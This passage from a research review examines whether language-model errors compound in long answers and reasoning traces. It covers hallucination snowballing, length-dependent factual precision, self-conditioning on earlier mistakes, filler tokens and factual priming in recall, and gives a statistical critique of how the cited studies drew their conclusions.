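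|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 5% | 2 | 4 | 87.1% | 98.3% |
| 5% for the first 40 claims, then 10% | 2 | 6 | 87.1% | 99.8% |
| 4.5% after a true claim, 14.5% after a false one | 2 | 4 | 84.2% | 97.5% |

In the first row, doubling the length doubles the number of false claims and cuts the chance of a flawless text from 12.9% to 1.7%. But factual precision stays at 95%, so each claim is as likely to be true in the long text as in the short one. Similarly, *Lost in Stories* (2026) found that the number of contradictions in generated stories grew roughly in proportion to their length.

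The expression $(1-e)^n$ assumes that errors are independent, meaning that an error in one claim does not change the chance of an error in another. The third row drops this assumption. The average error rate is still 5%, but the errors cluster, so slightly more texts have none. The correlation between neighbouring claims is 0.145 − 0.045 = 0.1. If errors had no effect on the next claim, the rate would stay at 4.5% and 80 claims would contain 3.6 false ones instead of 4, so a correlation of this size adds few errors.

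The chance of at least one error rises with length in every row, so that rise can't be used to tell the processes apart. Serval (2026) makes the same point about long tasks in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* and measures the error rate at each step instead.

For a reasoning trace, using $(1-e)^n$ as the chance of a right answer requires a second assumption, that the model never corrects itself. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, state both assumptions. If each step succeeds with probability $p$ and any error ruins the task, the number of steps a model can complete with probability $s$ is

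$$H_s = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}.$$

With 99% accuracy per step, a model has an even chance of completing 69 steps without an error. With 99.9% accuracy, it has the same chance of completing 693, so small improvements in accuracy allow much longer reasoning.

Self-correction changes the result even more. If a model makes an error in 5% of steps but repairs four-fifths of them before they do harm, only 1% of steps leave a lasting error. The chance of completing 80 steps without a lasting error is then 45%, compared with 1.7% if no errors are repaired. A check at the end can also catch errors from anywhere in the trace, and when it does, the extra text reduces the chance of a wrong answer. *Reasoning Shift* (2026) added "Wait, let's check everything again" to finished reasoning traces for hard mathematics problems, and both models tested gave better answers afterwards.

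### Snowballing

Some of the best-known evidence that one error leads to another comes from before the first reasoning models. Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023), in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, gave ChatGPT (then running GPT-3.5) and GPT-4 three sets of 500 yes-or-no questions:

- Is this number prime? (It always was.)
- Was there ever a US senator who represented this state and attended this college? (There never was.)
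- Given a list of 12 one-way flights, can you get from this city to that one? (You never could.)

The first token was "Yes" or "No" in 95.7% of GPT-4's responses and 98.4% of ChatGPT's, and an explanation followed. For example, GPT-4 answered that 9677 is not prime because it equals 13 × 745, but that product is 9685. Zhang and colleagues then asked each model about the false claims from its explanations in a new conversation. There, GPT-4 correctly answered that 13 is not a factor of 9677.

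| Model and task | Wrong when answering first | Wrong answers whose false justification the model rejected separately | Wrong when reasoning first |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, primes | 74.8% | 92.5% | 7.4% |
| GPT-4, senators | 87.0% | 74.3% | 0% |
| GPT-4, flights | 88.4% | 94.3% | 4.2% |
| GPT-4, average | 83.4% | 87.0% | 3.9% |
| ChatGPT, average | 60.1% | 67.4% | 9.4% |

The order matters because these questions take several steps to answer. Theoretical work suggests that models like these can't carry out all the steps while computing a single token, so a model that starts with "No" is guessing. The guess then becomes part of the text, and the model tends to write an explanation that fits it. To justify calling a prime number composite, for example, it has to invent a factorization. When Zhang and colleagues added "Let's think step by step" to the questions, the models reasoned before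 answering and made far fewer mistakes.

The separate questions are weaker evidence of what the models knew. The correct answer was essentially always that the claim was false, so a model that tended to say no would have done well. They were also much easier than the original questions.

Reasoning models write their trace before the answer, so they avoid committing to an answer before they reason. But a guess early in the trace might have the same effect as a guess at the start of an answer. GPT-4 still got 58 of the 1,500 questions wrong when it reasoned first, and in 55 of those cases its reasoning contained a false claim that it rejected when asked about it separately. In one trace, ChatGPT wrote that a city had three outgoing flights when it had two, then made up the third. These cases show that snowballing can happen within step-by-step reasoning, though reasoning first prevented most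 of the errors.

### Longer answers from GPT-4o

*How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, May 2025) tested whether errors spread in biographies and other descriptions, which, like most long answers, don't consist of a guess and its defence. Three of the four researchers also ran the comparison of 14 reasoning models. They asked GPT-4o for responses of about 100, 200, 300, 400 or 500 words on 183 people and 140 other subjects, such as the Hendra virus. Software split each response into claims and looked for support on Wikipedia, then through Google. Its verdicts agreed with the majority of three human checkers on 89% of 786 claims.

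Factual precision in the biographies fell from 94.5% at 100 words to 92.2% at 200 and 90.5% at 500. For the other subjects, it fell from 98.1% at 100 words to 96.9% at 500. The error rate therefore rises with length, although part of the increase may come from the checking. Longer answers probably contain more obscure details, and the software may fail to find support for some that are true.

Most of the rise in the error rate seems to come early. If claims are spread evenly through the text and a longer biography roughly extends a shorter one, the figures imply a precision of about 89.9% for the second hundred words and 89.4% for the next three hundred. In a separate test, precision was 97.1% in the first sentence and 90.8% in the rest of the biography. GPT-4o appears to open with facts it usually gets right, such as a person's nationality and profession, and then to make errors at a fairly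 steady rate.

Zhao, Liu and colleagues considered three explanations for the fall. They tested error propagation first, by measuring whether false claims tend to follow one another. Score each of the $n$ claims in a response 1 if it is unsupported and 0 if it is supported, and let $u_i$ be the score of claim $i$ minus the average score. The correlation between claims $k$ places apart is

$$r_k = \frac{u_1u_{1+k} + u_2u_{2+k} + \dots + u_{n-k}u_n}{u_1^2 + u_2^2 + \dots + u_n^2}.$$

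The correlation between errors was about 0.1 for neighbouring claims and close to zero for claims further apart. The third row of the invented example uses this correlation, which added less than half an error to 80 claims there. The link may not be causal. Neighbouring claims often concern the same event, so a model with little information about that event may get both wrong. The software may also split one invented sentence into several false claims.

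They also altered the first sentence and let GPT-4o continue from it. In one case they changed Harrison Ford's date of birth from July 13, 1942 to July 14, 1943.

| Part of the biography | Original first sentence | Altered first sentence |
|---|---|---|
| First sentence | 97.1% | 83.0% |
| Second sentence | 92.0% | 91.5% |
| Everything after the first sentence | 90.8% | 91.2% |

The false information barely affected what followed. This is better evidence about causes than the correlation, because the researchers introduced the error themselves. But the intervention was small, since the altered sentences were still 83% accurate and a wrong birthday has little bearing on which films an actor made. In the snowballing experiments, by contrast, the rest of the response had to justify the error. The two results are compatible if errors spread mainly to claims that depend on them.

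The researchers tested the second explanation, that a long context makes it harder to stay accurate, by having GPT-4o write a section on a person's early life or personal life, followed by a 200-word section on their career. They scored only the career section, and its precision barely changed when the earlier section was longer. It went from 92.5% to 92.3% when the early-life section grew from 100 to about 400 words, and from 92.5% to 92.8% when the personal-life section grew from about 150 to 450 words.

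Their third explanation, which they call facts exhaustion, is that a model uses its most reliable facts first and falls back on less certain ones when asked for more. To test it, they compared two ways of producing the same amount of text. In the single-topic condition, GPT-4o wrote 400 words about a person's early life and, in a separate response, 400 about their career. In the two-topic condition, it wrote two responses with 200 words on each subject, and the second response reversed the order of the subjects.

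For early life and career, precision was 86.0% when each response covered one topic and 88.3% when it covered both. For early life and personal life, the figures were 82.5% and 85.4%. Both conditions produced 400 words per topic, but only the single-topic condition put all 400 in one response. If the first 200 words on a topic are equally accurate in both conditions, precision for early life and career must fall by about 4.5 points, to 83.8%, in the second 200.

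Exhaustion of reliable facts explains these results better than error propagation or context length does. The test doesn't completely rule out propagation, since changing the subject might also stop errors from spreading. One of the study's examples also fits exhaustion poorly. In a 100-word biography of the Indian judge Nisar Ahmad Kakru, GPT-4o correctly gave February 2010 as the date he became chief justice of the Andhra Pradesh High Court, but in the 200-word version it gave 2009. The model evidently hadn't run out of facts about his appointment when it made the error.

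These experiments tested only GPT-4o and examined only its final answers. A model writing a biography has to keep adding new facts, whereas a model that is reasoning can return to the same claim repeatedly, check it or abandon it. Exhaustion could still occur during reasoning if the model runs out of relevant facts and starts inventing them, but these experiments didn't test for that.

### Mistakes already in the context

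In *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers*, Obaid ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš (2025) appear to have found much stronger error propagation. They tested 16 models with 1 to 12 billion parameters on 600 topics, with prompts that each asked for five facts. Accuracy fell from 51.3% on the first fact to 30.1% on the fifth. Accuracy was 45% when the previous answer was right, 57% after four right answers, and 24% after three wrong answers in a row.

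Streaks like these can arise even if no answer affects the next. Half of the topics came from Wikipedia's most viewed pages and half from its least viewed. Suppose a model gets 60% of facts right on familiar topics and 20% on obscure ones, and no answer affects another. Three wrong answers would then suggest that the topic is obscure, so the next answer is likely to be wrong too. In this hypothetical case, accuracy is 50% after a right answer, 24% if the first three answers are wrong and 60% if the first four are right. These figures are so close to the measured ones that the streaks provide little evidence of compounding.

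Sinha and colleagues avoided this problem by controlling the errors. They gave models a dictionary that assigned a number to each of 100 words. On each turn, the user named a word, and the model had to add its number to a running total. All but the smallest models were almost perfectly accurate on the first turn, but Qwen3-32B, the best of the Qwen and Gemma models in this test, made a mistake within 15 turns more than half the time.

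The researchers then replaced the models' earlier answers with ones containing a chosen share of errors. They measured whether the model added the right number in turn 100, regardless of whether the total it started from was correct, so a wrong total carried over from earlier turns could not lower the score. The more errors the history contained, the less accurate the addition in turn 100 was. Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning, and suggest that a model trained to predict likely text continues a history full of mistakes with more mistakes.

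Accuracy also fell somewhat when the history was entirely correct, so length had its own effect. Over 100 turns, length alone had little effect on larger models, but errors in the history still lowered their accuracy, including that of DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, which have hundreds of billions of parameters or more.

Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on did not show self-conditioning. They were about as accurate in turn 100 after a history of wrong answers as after a history of correct ones. However, the software removed the reasoning traces of earlier turns, and the models did not refer back to their previous answers. The experiment therefore shows that reasoning models can ignore errors in earlier answers, but not whether they can ignore errors earlier in the trace they are still writing. Non-reasoning Gemma models still showed self-conditioning when their history included step-by-step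 working with errors in it.

Another test by Sinha and colleagues is more informative about single traces. They gave models many words at once and measured how many numbers they could add with at least 80% accuracy. GPT-5 could add 2,176, Claude Sonnet 4 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. If GPT-5 added the numbers one by one, it made less than one uncorrected error in about 9,700 steps. So long reasoning doesn't have to fail from accumulated errors, at least in arithmetic with all the numbers in view. A model can check a sum by recalculating it, but without sources it can check a remembered date only against its other memories.

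Amit, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth*, found that errors in a model's final answer can lead to more errors later in that answer. In one task, the model replaced each letter in a DNA sequence with its partner (A with T, C with G). The researchers changed letters the model had already written, making correct ones wrong or wrong ones correct, and had it write a later letter again. Adding errors made the later letter less likely to be right, and correcting errors helped by a smaller amount. Errors throughout the earlier answer had about twice the effect of errors in the last ten letters.

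In the biographies, by contrast, an altered sentence barely mattered. A model translating a long, repetitive sequence may use its own output to track its position, so corrupting that output could make it lose its position. Almost nothing in a biography depends on the birthday in this way. Amit and colleagues also estimated that length separately lowered accuracy by 43 percentage points, with 95% of the drop occurring within about 67 letters. They did not vary length experimentally, so this estimate is less secure than the effect of the altered letters.

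An error can also persist without causing new ones. Serval had Qwen3-8B, with reasoning off, process a series of records and number each one. Normally it made no counting errors in 8,000 steps. When Serval raised one number in the model's earlier output by 10, the model continued counting from the wrong number in all 20 runs. It still added one correctly each time, so every later number was off by 10. With a reminder of the true count before every message, all 20 runs returned to the right number within two steps. This suggests that outside information could also stop a model from carrying an early error through a reasoning trace.

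The same task shows how an error rate can rise without early errors causing later ones. The model also had to recognize records it had already seen, and its error rate rose from about 0.2% per step in the first half to 1.1% in the second. But repeats separated by 150 or 300 steps, which were harder to recognize, could occur only late in the task. Repeats separated by 5 or 40 steps caused no more misses in the second half than in the first. The model also mistook new records for old ones far more often late in the task, when there were more old records to confuse them with.

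Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *The Deterministic Horizon*, argue that the error rate rises because models lose track of their own earlier steps. They tested puzzles that require an exact sequence of moves. GPT-4o solved 78% of those that needed at least 10 moves and 34% of those that needed at least 30. At a constant error rate, success on the longer puzzles would have been $0.78^3$, or about 47%. Their model has the error rate grow with each step $d$:

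$$\epsilon(d) = \epsilon_0 + cd.$$

Guo and colleagues' values for GPT-4o imply an error rate that starts at about 2% and rises by 0.1 percentage points per step. The chance of completing 22 steps without an error is about 50%, compared with 64% if the rate stayed at 2%. They also report that an error in one step makes an error in the next more likely. But they estimated the rising rate by comparing short puzzles with long ones, and long puzzles may be harder for other reasons, such as having more possible routes to search. They also limit the theory to tasks that require exact tracking, so it doesn't predict what happens when a model tries to recall a fact.

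### The best length for reasoning

If every step carries a risk of error, it might seem that the shortest reasoning should be best. But a model that skips steps has to do more in each one. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *When More is Less*, describe this trade-off with a formula for sums that need $T$ additions. A model of capability $M$ divides the work into $N$ steps, and its accuracy is

$$A(N) = \alpha\left[(1-\sigma)\left(1-\frac{T}{NM}\right)\right]^N.$$

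Here $\sigma$ is the chance of setting up the wrong subproblem in a step, $T/(NM)$ is the chance of then solving it incorrectly, and $\alpha$ is a constant. More steps make each subproblem easier but also add chances to set one up wrongly.

With the invented values $T/M = 0.5$, $\sigma = 0.02$ and $\alpha = 1$, accuracy is 49% with one step, 54% with three and 40% with twenty. The decline comes entirely from $\sigma$. If $\sigma$ were zero, accuracy would keep rising with the number of steps, towards 61%. The formula also predicts a decline partly because it has no separate term for checking or backtracking, so extra steps can't repair earlier ones.

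The experiments did show a peak in accuracy. When Wu and colleagues trained small models on sums with 24 additions, accuracy was 96% with 5 steps and 68% with 24. They also had each model write 60 solutions of varied length to each of 30 competition mathematics problems. The most accurate length was 14 steps for a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters and 4 steps for one with 72 billion. The best length was greater for harder problems. *Critical Thinking* (2025) found a similar peak across many models and ten tasks involving logic or keeping track of changes. *How does Chain of Thought decompose complex tasks?* (2026) also predicts that the best length is shorter for more capable models, although the hardest mathematics problems it tested had no clear best length.

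Models tend to reason for longer on harder questions, which is probably why *Between Underthinking and Overthinking* (2025) found longer traces behind wrong answers. *Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning* (2025) controlled for difficulty by comparing several attempts at the same question. On mathematics benchmarks, the shortest attempts were on average 2 to 16 percentage points more accurate than randomly chosen ones, depending on the model, and the longest were clearly less accurate than randomly chosen ones. But an error may also make an attempt longer, as the model tries to recover from it.

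Training can also change this relationship. *Through the Valley* (2025) trained small models on examples of long reasoning. After 8,000 examples, most of the models wrote much longer responses and made more arithmetic errors, which the study attributes to compounding. With more examples, their accuracy gradually recovered. If compounding was the cause, the models evidently learned either to make fewer errors or to fix more of them.

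*On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) trained models to reason at different lengths. In both mathematics and programming, accuracy peaked at an intermediate length. But the most common answer from many attempts kept getting more accurate with longer reasoning, even where the accuracy of single attempts levelled off or fell. Longer reasoning therefore made wrong answers more varied without making any one of them more common than the right answer. Accidental slips in different places would produce this pattern. If models usually justified the same wrong guess, the most common answer should also have become less accurate.

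## Does recalling related facts lead a model to the answer or away from it?

Claims early in a reasoning trace can also be true, and a true claim may help the model find the answer. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) found that reasoning helps even when the model only has to recall a simple fact from training, such as the year of an award, partly because it recalls related facts along the way. They also found that traces containing false facts less often end in a correct answer, and concluded that the false facts caused the lower accuracy. The evidence that recalling related facts helps is much stronger than the evidence that false facts do harm.

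### A hundred attempts at each question

Gekhman and colleagues tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-32B, each with reasoning on and off. They used 1,000 questions from SimpleQA Verified and 1,000 from EntityQuestions, which inserts names into templates such as "Who is the author of [X]?" Each model answered every question up to 100 times in each mode.

Their main measure is pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts is correct. If $c$ of the 100 attempts at a question were correct, the estimate for that question is

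$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{100-c}{k}}{\binom{100}{k}}.$$

The fraction is the share of possible sets of $k$ attempts that contain no correct answer. A question with two correct attempts scores 2% at $k = 1$, 19% at $k = 10$ and 75% at $k = 50$. Averaged over all questions, pass@1 is ordinary accuracy, while pass@k at high $k$ measures whether the model can produce the answer at all.

Reasoning raised pass@k for all three models on both sets of questions. For Qwen3-32B on SimpleQA Verified, it nearly doubled the score at some values of $k$. The gain doesn't seem to come from breaking questions into steps. About 90% of the questions in SimpleQA Verified need only one fact, and the more complex ones showed no sign of benefiting more, although there were few of them.

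A model can have a high pass@k without having learned the answer. If it guesses at random among 20 plausible years, it is right 5% of the time, but it has a better than 99% chance of hitting the right year at least once in 100 attempts. Reasoning could therefore raise pass@k just by making the guesses more varied. For Qwen3-32B, the software chose each token from the most likely ones that together held 95% of the probability with reasoning on, but only 80% with reasoning off, so this setting alone probably made the answers without reasoning less varied.

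More varied guessing can't explain Gemini 2.5 Flash's improvement. The model had the same settings in both modes, and its accuracy on single attempts also rose, from 20.6% to about 28% on SimpleQA Verified and from 45.7% to about 57% on EntityQuestions.

But neither measure distinguishes a wrong answer from an abstention, so a study that counts only correct answers would miss the rise in wrong answers that Zhao and colleagues found when they turned on reasoning in this model.

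### Text without content

Much of the gain doesn't depend on the content of the reasoning trace. Gekhman and colleagues replaced each of Gemini 2.5 Flash's traces with "Let me think." repeated to the same length, then had the model answer.

| What came before the answer | SimpleQA Verified | EntityQuestions |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (reasoning off) | 20.6% | 45.7% |
| Filler as long as the trace | 26.2% | 55.4% |
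| The model's own trace | 27.9% | 56.9% |

The last row leaves out a few questions (25 in one set and 39 in the other), so the comparison is approximate, but filler seems to provide most of the improvement in accuracy. The model might also work better in reasoning mode because it had more training in that mode. To check this, the researchers tried filler containing a single "Let me think." It did worse than the full-length filler, so the length matters too.

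Filler tokens can help because a model computes each token in a fixed number of layers, which limits how much it can compute before it starts to answer. Each extra token adds more computation, and the model can use all of the results when it answers.

*Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026) found direct evidence for this in large open models. DeepSeek V3 correctly answered 54% of questions such as "What is the age at which Mozart died plus 93?" when it had to answer immediately, and about 72% when 100 or more dots came between the question and the answer. The researchers then took pairs of questions with the same number to add but different facts to recall, and copied the model's internal activity at the dots from one question to the other. The first question's answer rose from about 96th place to 11th among the model's candidates for the second question, and the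 model gave that answer outright in 13% of pairs. The activity at the dots evidently held information about the recalled fact.

The ability to use filler in place of reasoning is fairly new. Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024), in *Let’s Think Dot by Dot*, trained small models to use dots this way, but found it difficult to teach them. *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, a blog post from December 2025, reports that counting to 300 raised Claude Opus 4.5's score on easy competition mathematics from 45% to 51%. But counting to 100 lowered Gemini 3 Pro's score on arithmetic from 53% to 32%.

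Too much filler also makes recall worse. On SimpleQA Verified, Gemini 2.5 Flash improved with filler up to about 2,048 tokens, then declined at 4,096, 8,192 and 16,384. Gekhman and colleagues measured this with a weighted average of the relative gains in pass@k. Values of $k$ above 70 have more than half the weight, so the best length for a single answer could be different.

Filler contains no false claims for a model to build on and no associations to follow, so length alone must be able to impair recall. It is unclear how much this matters for real reasoning, because models don't normally write "Let me think." thousands of times.

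Filler is also close to the control needed to test the analogy with false memory, which is text that is as long as a reasoning trace but adds no detail. If adding detail mostly did harm, the model should have given fewer correct answers with its own traces than with filler, but it gave slightly more. This is evidence against a strong version of the hypothesis, at least for traces of ordinary length. A weaker version could still be true if the model's own traces also led to more wrong answers and fewer abstentions, which these figures can't show.

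### The kings of Nepal

Reasoning traces for simple questions mostly contain candidate answers, plans for searches that the model can't run, and recalled facts related to the question, with few arguments. Gekhman and colleagues suggest that these facts make the answer easier to retrieve, much as *dough* and *flour* bring *bread* to mind in people. They call this effect factual priming.

To test this, the researchers had a language model extract the factual statements from each of Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning traces. They removed statements that repeated the question or gave away either the correct answer or the one Gemini had settled on. Gemini then answered the question again using only the remaining facts, either in place of its reasoning trace or as extra context with reasoning off. In both cases, the facts helped considerably more than filler of about the same length. On EntityQuestions,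 replacing the trace with the facts worked as well as the full trace and used far fewer tokens.

One question was to name the tenth king of Nepal. With reasoning off, the model incorrectly answered Jitari Malla. With reasoning on, it listed all ten kings and correctly answered Birendra Bir Bikram Shah Dev. The researchers then gave the model the first nine kings from that list, with reasoning off, and it again named Birendra. With filler in place of the list, it named the seventh king.

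Besides priming the answer, the list in this example may help the model infer it. A model that has listed the seventh king can rule him out as the tenth, and knowing the ninth king narrows down his successor. These simple inferences would fail if the facts were wrong. If the list left out one king, the model could give the eleventh king as the tenth.

The filter kept statements that mentioned the answer without linking it to the question, so some lists may have contained hints. When a stricter filter removed every mention of the answer, the facts helped less, but still considerably more than filler. This is good evidence that related facts help even when the answer isn't among them. The limit from information theory still applies because the facts add nothing to the information already in the weights, but they make some of it easier to retrieve.

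In *From Storage to Access*, Ying, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained one model to write facts that help a second model, whose weights stayed fixed, answer questions. On questions that require combining several facts, this raised Qwen2.5-7B's average accuracy from 24.4% to 31.3%. A language model judged that over 80% of the added facts could not have come from the limited information given with the question, so they probably came from the first model's weights. However, the gain in accuracy is weaker evidence for priming, because an added fact could supply a missing step in the solution or even the answer itself.

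### False facts in the trace

If true facts help a model find the answer, false ones might lead it to a wrong answer. Gekhman and colleagues looked for this effect in the 100 traces that Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote for each question. They used the same model with web search to check each extracted fact separately. They called a trace clean if all its facts were correct and hallucinated if at least one was false. They discarded traces that had no facts or had facts the checker couldn't judge.

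| | Clean traces ending in a correct answer | Hallucinated traces ending in a correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA Verified | 41.4% | 26.4% |
| EntityQuestions | 71.1% | 32.2% |

The checker was told to mark a fact as incorrect if it found no evidence either way, so it probably rejected some obscure but true facts. The researchers checked 20 of its labels by hand and found them all accurate, but that result is compatible with an error rate of up to about 14%.

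A bigger problem is that a hard question could cause both the false facts and the wrong answer, just as an obscure topic can cause a streak of errors in which no error causes the next. To control for this, Gekhman and colleagues compared traces for the same question. They kept questions with at least 10 clean and 10 hallucinated traces, and dropped questions that the model always got right or always got wrong in both groups.

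For each remaining question, let $x$ be the share of clean traces that ended in a correct answer and $y$ the same share for hallucinated traces. If false facts made no difference, the points would scatter around the line $y = x$, which has a slope of 1. The fitted lines had slopes of 0.84 and 0.86. The researchers took this to mean that false facts make a correct answer less likely even when the question is the same.

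### Could noise lower the slope?

A slope below 1 can arise even if false facts have no effect. Suppose the model's true chance of answering a question correctly is $p$, with or without a false fact in the trace. With only $n$ clean traces, $x$ will be somewhat above or below $p$ by chance, and $y$, which comes from other traces, won't share that luck. The result is the same regression toward the mean that complicates the experiments on imagination inflation. The expected slope is

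$$\frac{\operatorname{Cov}(x,y)}{\operatorname{Var}(x)} = \frac{\operatorname{Var}(p)}{\operatorname{Var}(p) + \operatorname{E}[p(1-p)]/n}.$$

If the values of $p$ are spread evenly between 0 and 1, then $\operatorname{Var}(p) = 1/12$ and $\operatorname{E}[p(1-p)] = 1/6$, so the slope simplifies to $n/(n+2)$. This gives a slope of 0.83 with 10 clean traces per question, 0.91 with 20 and 0.96 with 50. Noise alone could therefore produce the reported slopes if most questions had only slightly more than the minimum of 10 clean traces, or if they had about 25 and the values of $p$ were closer to 0.5.

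Noise would tilt the line without moving its centre, so points would lie above the diagonal on the left and below it on the right. A real effect would lower the points on average. We can't tell these cases apart from the slope unless the researchers forced the line through the origin. If they did, noise with 10 traces would lower the slope only to about 0.95, and most of the reported gap would be real.

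Even at face value, the slopes suggest a much smaller effect than the pooled figures. For SimpleQA Verified, a line through the origin with a slope of 0.84 means that traces with a false fact are right 16% less often, compared with 36% when all questions are pooled. For EntityQuestions, the reduction is 14% based on the slope and 55% when pooled. Most of the pooled gap probably comes from differences between questions rather than from the false facts.

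### Choosing the clean traces

Another of the study's results can be used to estimate the average within each question, which noise doesn't bias. Gekhman and colleagues simulated a system that discards some of the model's traces before answering. For each question, they calculated the chance of a correct answer from a random trace, from a random trace that states facts, and from a random trace whose facts are all correct. They then averaged each chance over the questions that had all three kinds of trace.

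| Traces kept | SimpleQA Verified | EntityQuestions |
|---|---|---|
| All | 27.9% | 56.9% |
| Those that state facts | 30.2% | 58.4% |
| Those with only correct facts | 31.3% | 59.8% |

Keeping only the reasoning traces that stated facts and contained no false ones raised accuracy by 3.4 percentage points on SimpleQA Verified and 2.9 on EntityQuestions. On SimpleQA Verified, two-thirds of the gain came from requiring traces to state facts at all, which fits the idea that recalling facts is useful. Requiring the facts to be correct added 1.1 points on SimpleQA Verified and 1.4 on EntityQuestions.

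These last two differences compare traces for the same question, and regression toward the mean can't create them. If a third of the traces that state facts contained a false one, the differences would correspond to a gap of roughly 3 to 4 points between clean and hallucinated traces, far less than the pooled gaps of 15 and 39 points. The effect is in the expected direction on both sets of questions, but it is small, and the table gives no margins of error.

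This selection has limited practical use because it needs a checker with web search, and a system that can search the web could look up the answer directly. Gekhman and colleagues suggest rewarding correct facts during training instead, which is close to what Li and Ng did when they scored individual sentences against Wikipedia.

### What inserting false facts would add

Comparing traces for the same question still doesn't show that false facts cause wrong answers. The model may settle on a wrong answer first and then invent facts to support it, as gpt-oss-20b seems to have done with the date of John Mylopoulos's fellowship. Trace length could also explain the link, because longer traces have more chances to include a false fact and the length itself may reduce accuracy. *Thinking to Recall* says the audit demonstrates that false facts make wrong answers more likely. In a later summary for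 Google's research blog, also titled *Thinking to recall*, Gekhman and Herzig (2026) write more cautiously that factual priming "might be fragile".

An experiment could settle this by changing one fact in a reasoning trace and having the model answer again. The researchers would choose which traces to change at random, so that a difference in the answers couldn't be due to the difficulty of the question or to a wrong answer the model had already chosen. They would also need a control, because any edit might disrupt the model. *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation* (2026) proposes such a design for tasks with calculable answers. It changes one intermediate value and compares the result with that of a placebo edit that keeps the meaning the same.

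Researchers have inserted errors into reasoning in other settings, with mixed results. In *When Reasoning Traces Conflict with Evidence* (2026), researchers wrote a wrong title into the reasoning traces of Qwen3 models that were answering questions about documents. The models gave that title as their answer in 27.5% to 41.8% of these cases, even though the evidence was available to them. But the inserted title was already a wrong conclusion, so the models only had to copy it, whereas a false fact about a related matter would have to influence the answer less directly.

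*Chemical Chain-of-Thought Functions as a Hallucination-Prone Molecular Scratchpad* (2026) found that related claims in a model's reasoning had almost no effect on its answer. Corrupting statements about which groups of atoms a molecule contained barely changed the probability of the model's answer, and replacing words with synonyms had a similar effect. Swapping the whole reasoning trace for another changed about 30% of previously correct answers. But the model could get the molecule's structure from the question and ignore the false statement. On a closed-book question, it would have only its own weights to draw on apart from the false statement.

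False facts may do harm only when the answer depends on them, which would fit the small effect of a wrong birthday on GPT-4o's biographies. The most useful experiment would therefore vary the false fact's relevance. In the Nepal example, researchers could insert an extra king between the fourth and fifth, or misdate one coronation. If priming works as Gekhman and colleagues propose, the extra king should do more damage. The experiment should also count wrong answers separately from abstentions, since a contradiction in the list might make the model decline to answer.

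### Stored facts and missing facts

Whether recalling related facts helps a model should depend on whether it has learned the answer. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* with 13 models and 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. One of the facts is that the bassist Bobby Paterson formed the band Love and Money with three former members of another band, Friends Again.

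To test whether a model had stored the fact, researchers gave it the opening of the Wikipedia article, up to the words "along with bassist", and had it continue without reasoning. They also tried the same opening followed by a question. The fact counted as stored if, out of eight attempts, more than half of the gradable responses to either task were correct. For the fact to count as known, the model had to pass a harder test without the article, which asked two questions about who the bassist was and two about which band he formed. Most of its responses to each question had to be correct.

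GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95% to 98% of the facts, but without reasoning they failed to recall roughly a quarter to a third of them. Reasoning reduced that share to 11% or 12%. It helped most where direct recall was weakest, improving Gemini 3 Pro's recall by 20 points for facts from rarely viewed pages and 11 points for facts from popular ones.

In models trained to reason, reasoning recovered 40% to 65% of the stored facts that the models could not give directly, but less than 20% of the missing ones. Reasoning also made their correct answers more consistent over the eight attempts, which more varied guessing can't do. When Gemma 3 models, which had no such training, were told to reason step by step, they more often got at least one attempt right but were less consistent. The benefit may therefore depend on training as well as on writing more text.

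The contrast between stored and missing facts is large but less exact than it looks. In the strongest models, only about 40 to 110 of the 2,150 facts counted as missing. The test may also have counted some stored facts as missing, which could explain a few of the "missing" facts that reasoning recovered, or the model could have inferred them from other facts. Some stored facts near the 50% threshold would have become "known" if the model had answered again without reasoning.

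The same process could then help with one question and hurt with another. As an invented example, suppose a model can't answer 100 questions directly and declines them all. With reasoning, it reaches the correct answer to half of the questions whose answers it has stored and a tenth of those whose answers it hasn't. It answers half of the remaining questions wrongly instead of declining. If 80 of the answers are stored, reasoning produces 42 correct answers and 29 wrong ones. If only 20 are stored, it produces 18 correct answers and 41 wrong ones. The model recalls related facts and uses them to reach an answer in both cases, but there is less to find when the answer isn't stored, and plausible related facts may make a guess look better supported than it is.

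Only the first half of this account has direct support. Calderon and colleagues calculated each score from correct and incorrect answers alone and left out abstentions, so their results can't show whether reasoning made models invent answers they would otherwise have declined to give. That also couldn't have happened often, because the models were already answering almost everything. Abstentions and other responses that the graders couldn't mark as right or wrong made up less than 5% of the total.

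Other evidence for the second half is indirect. Zhao and colleagues didn't test whether gpt-oss-20b had stored the answers to the questions it declined at lower effort but answered at high effort. *PhantomBench*, in which the model cannot have stored any answer, provides no evidence that longer reasoning increases fabrication, but its prompts did not invite the model to abstain. A better test would use Calderon and colleagues' method to sort facts into stored and missing, tell the model that it may decline, and count its wrong answers in each group after short and long reasoning.

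## Does long reasoning lose touch with the evidence in front of the model?

A model may fabricate an answer to a closed-book question because it never learned the right one. That doesn't explain false answers about a photograph or document in the model's context, which stays available however long the model reasons. An experiment still has to rule out that the model misread the evidence at the start. If it does, and false descriptions become more common as the reasoning trace grows, associative drift is a more plausible cause. There is now good evidence that a reasoning trace can override an image the model reads correctly, but much weaker evidence that this gets worse with length.

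### Length and accuracy on images

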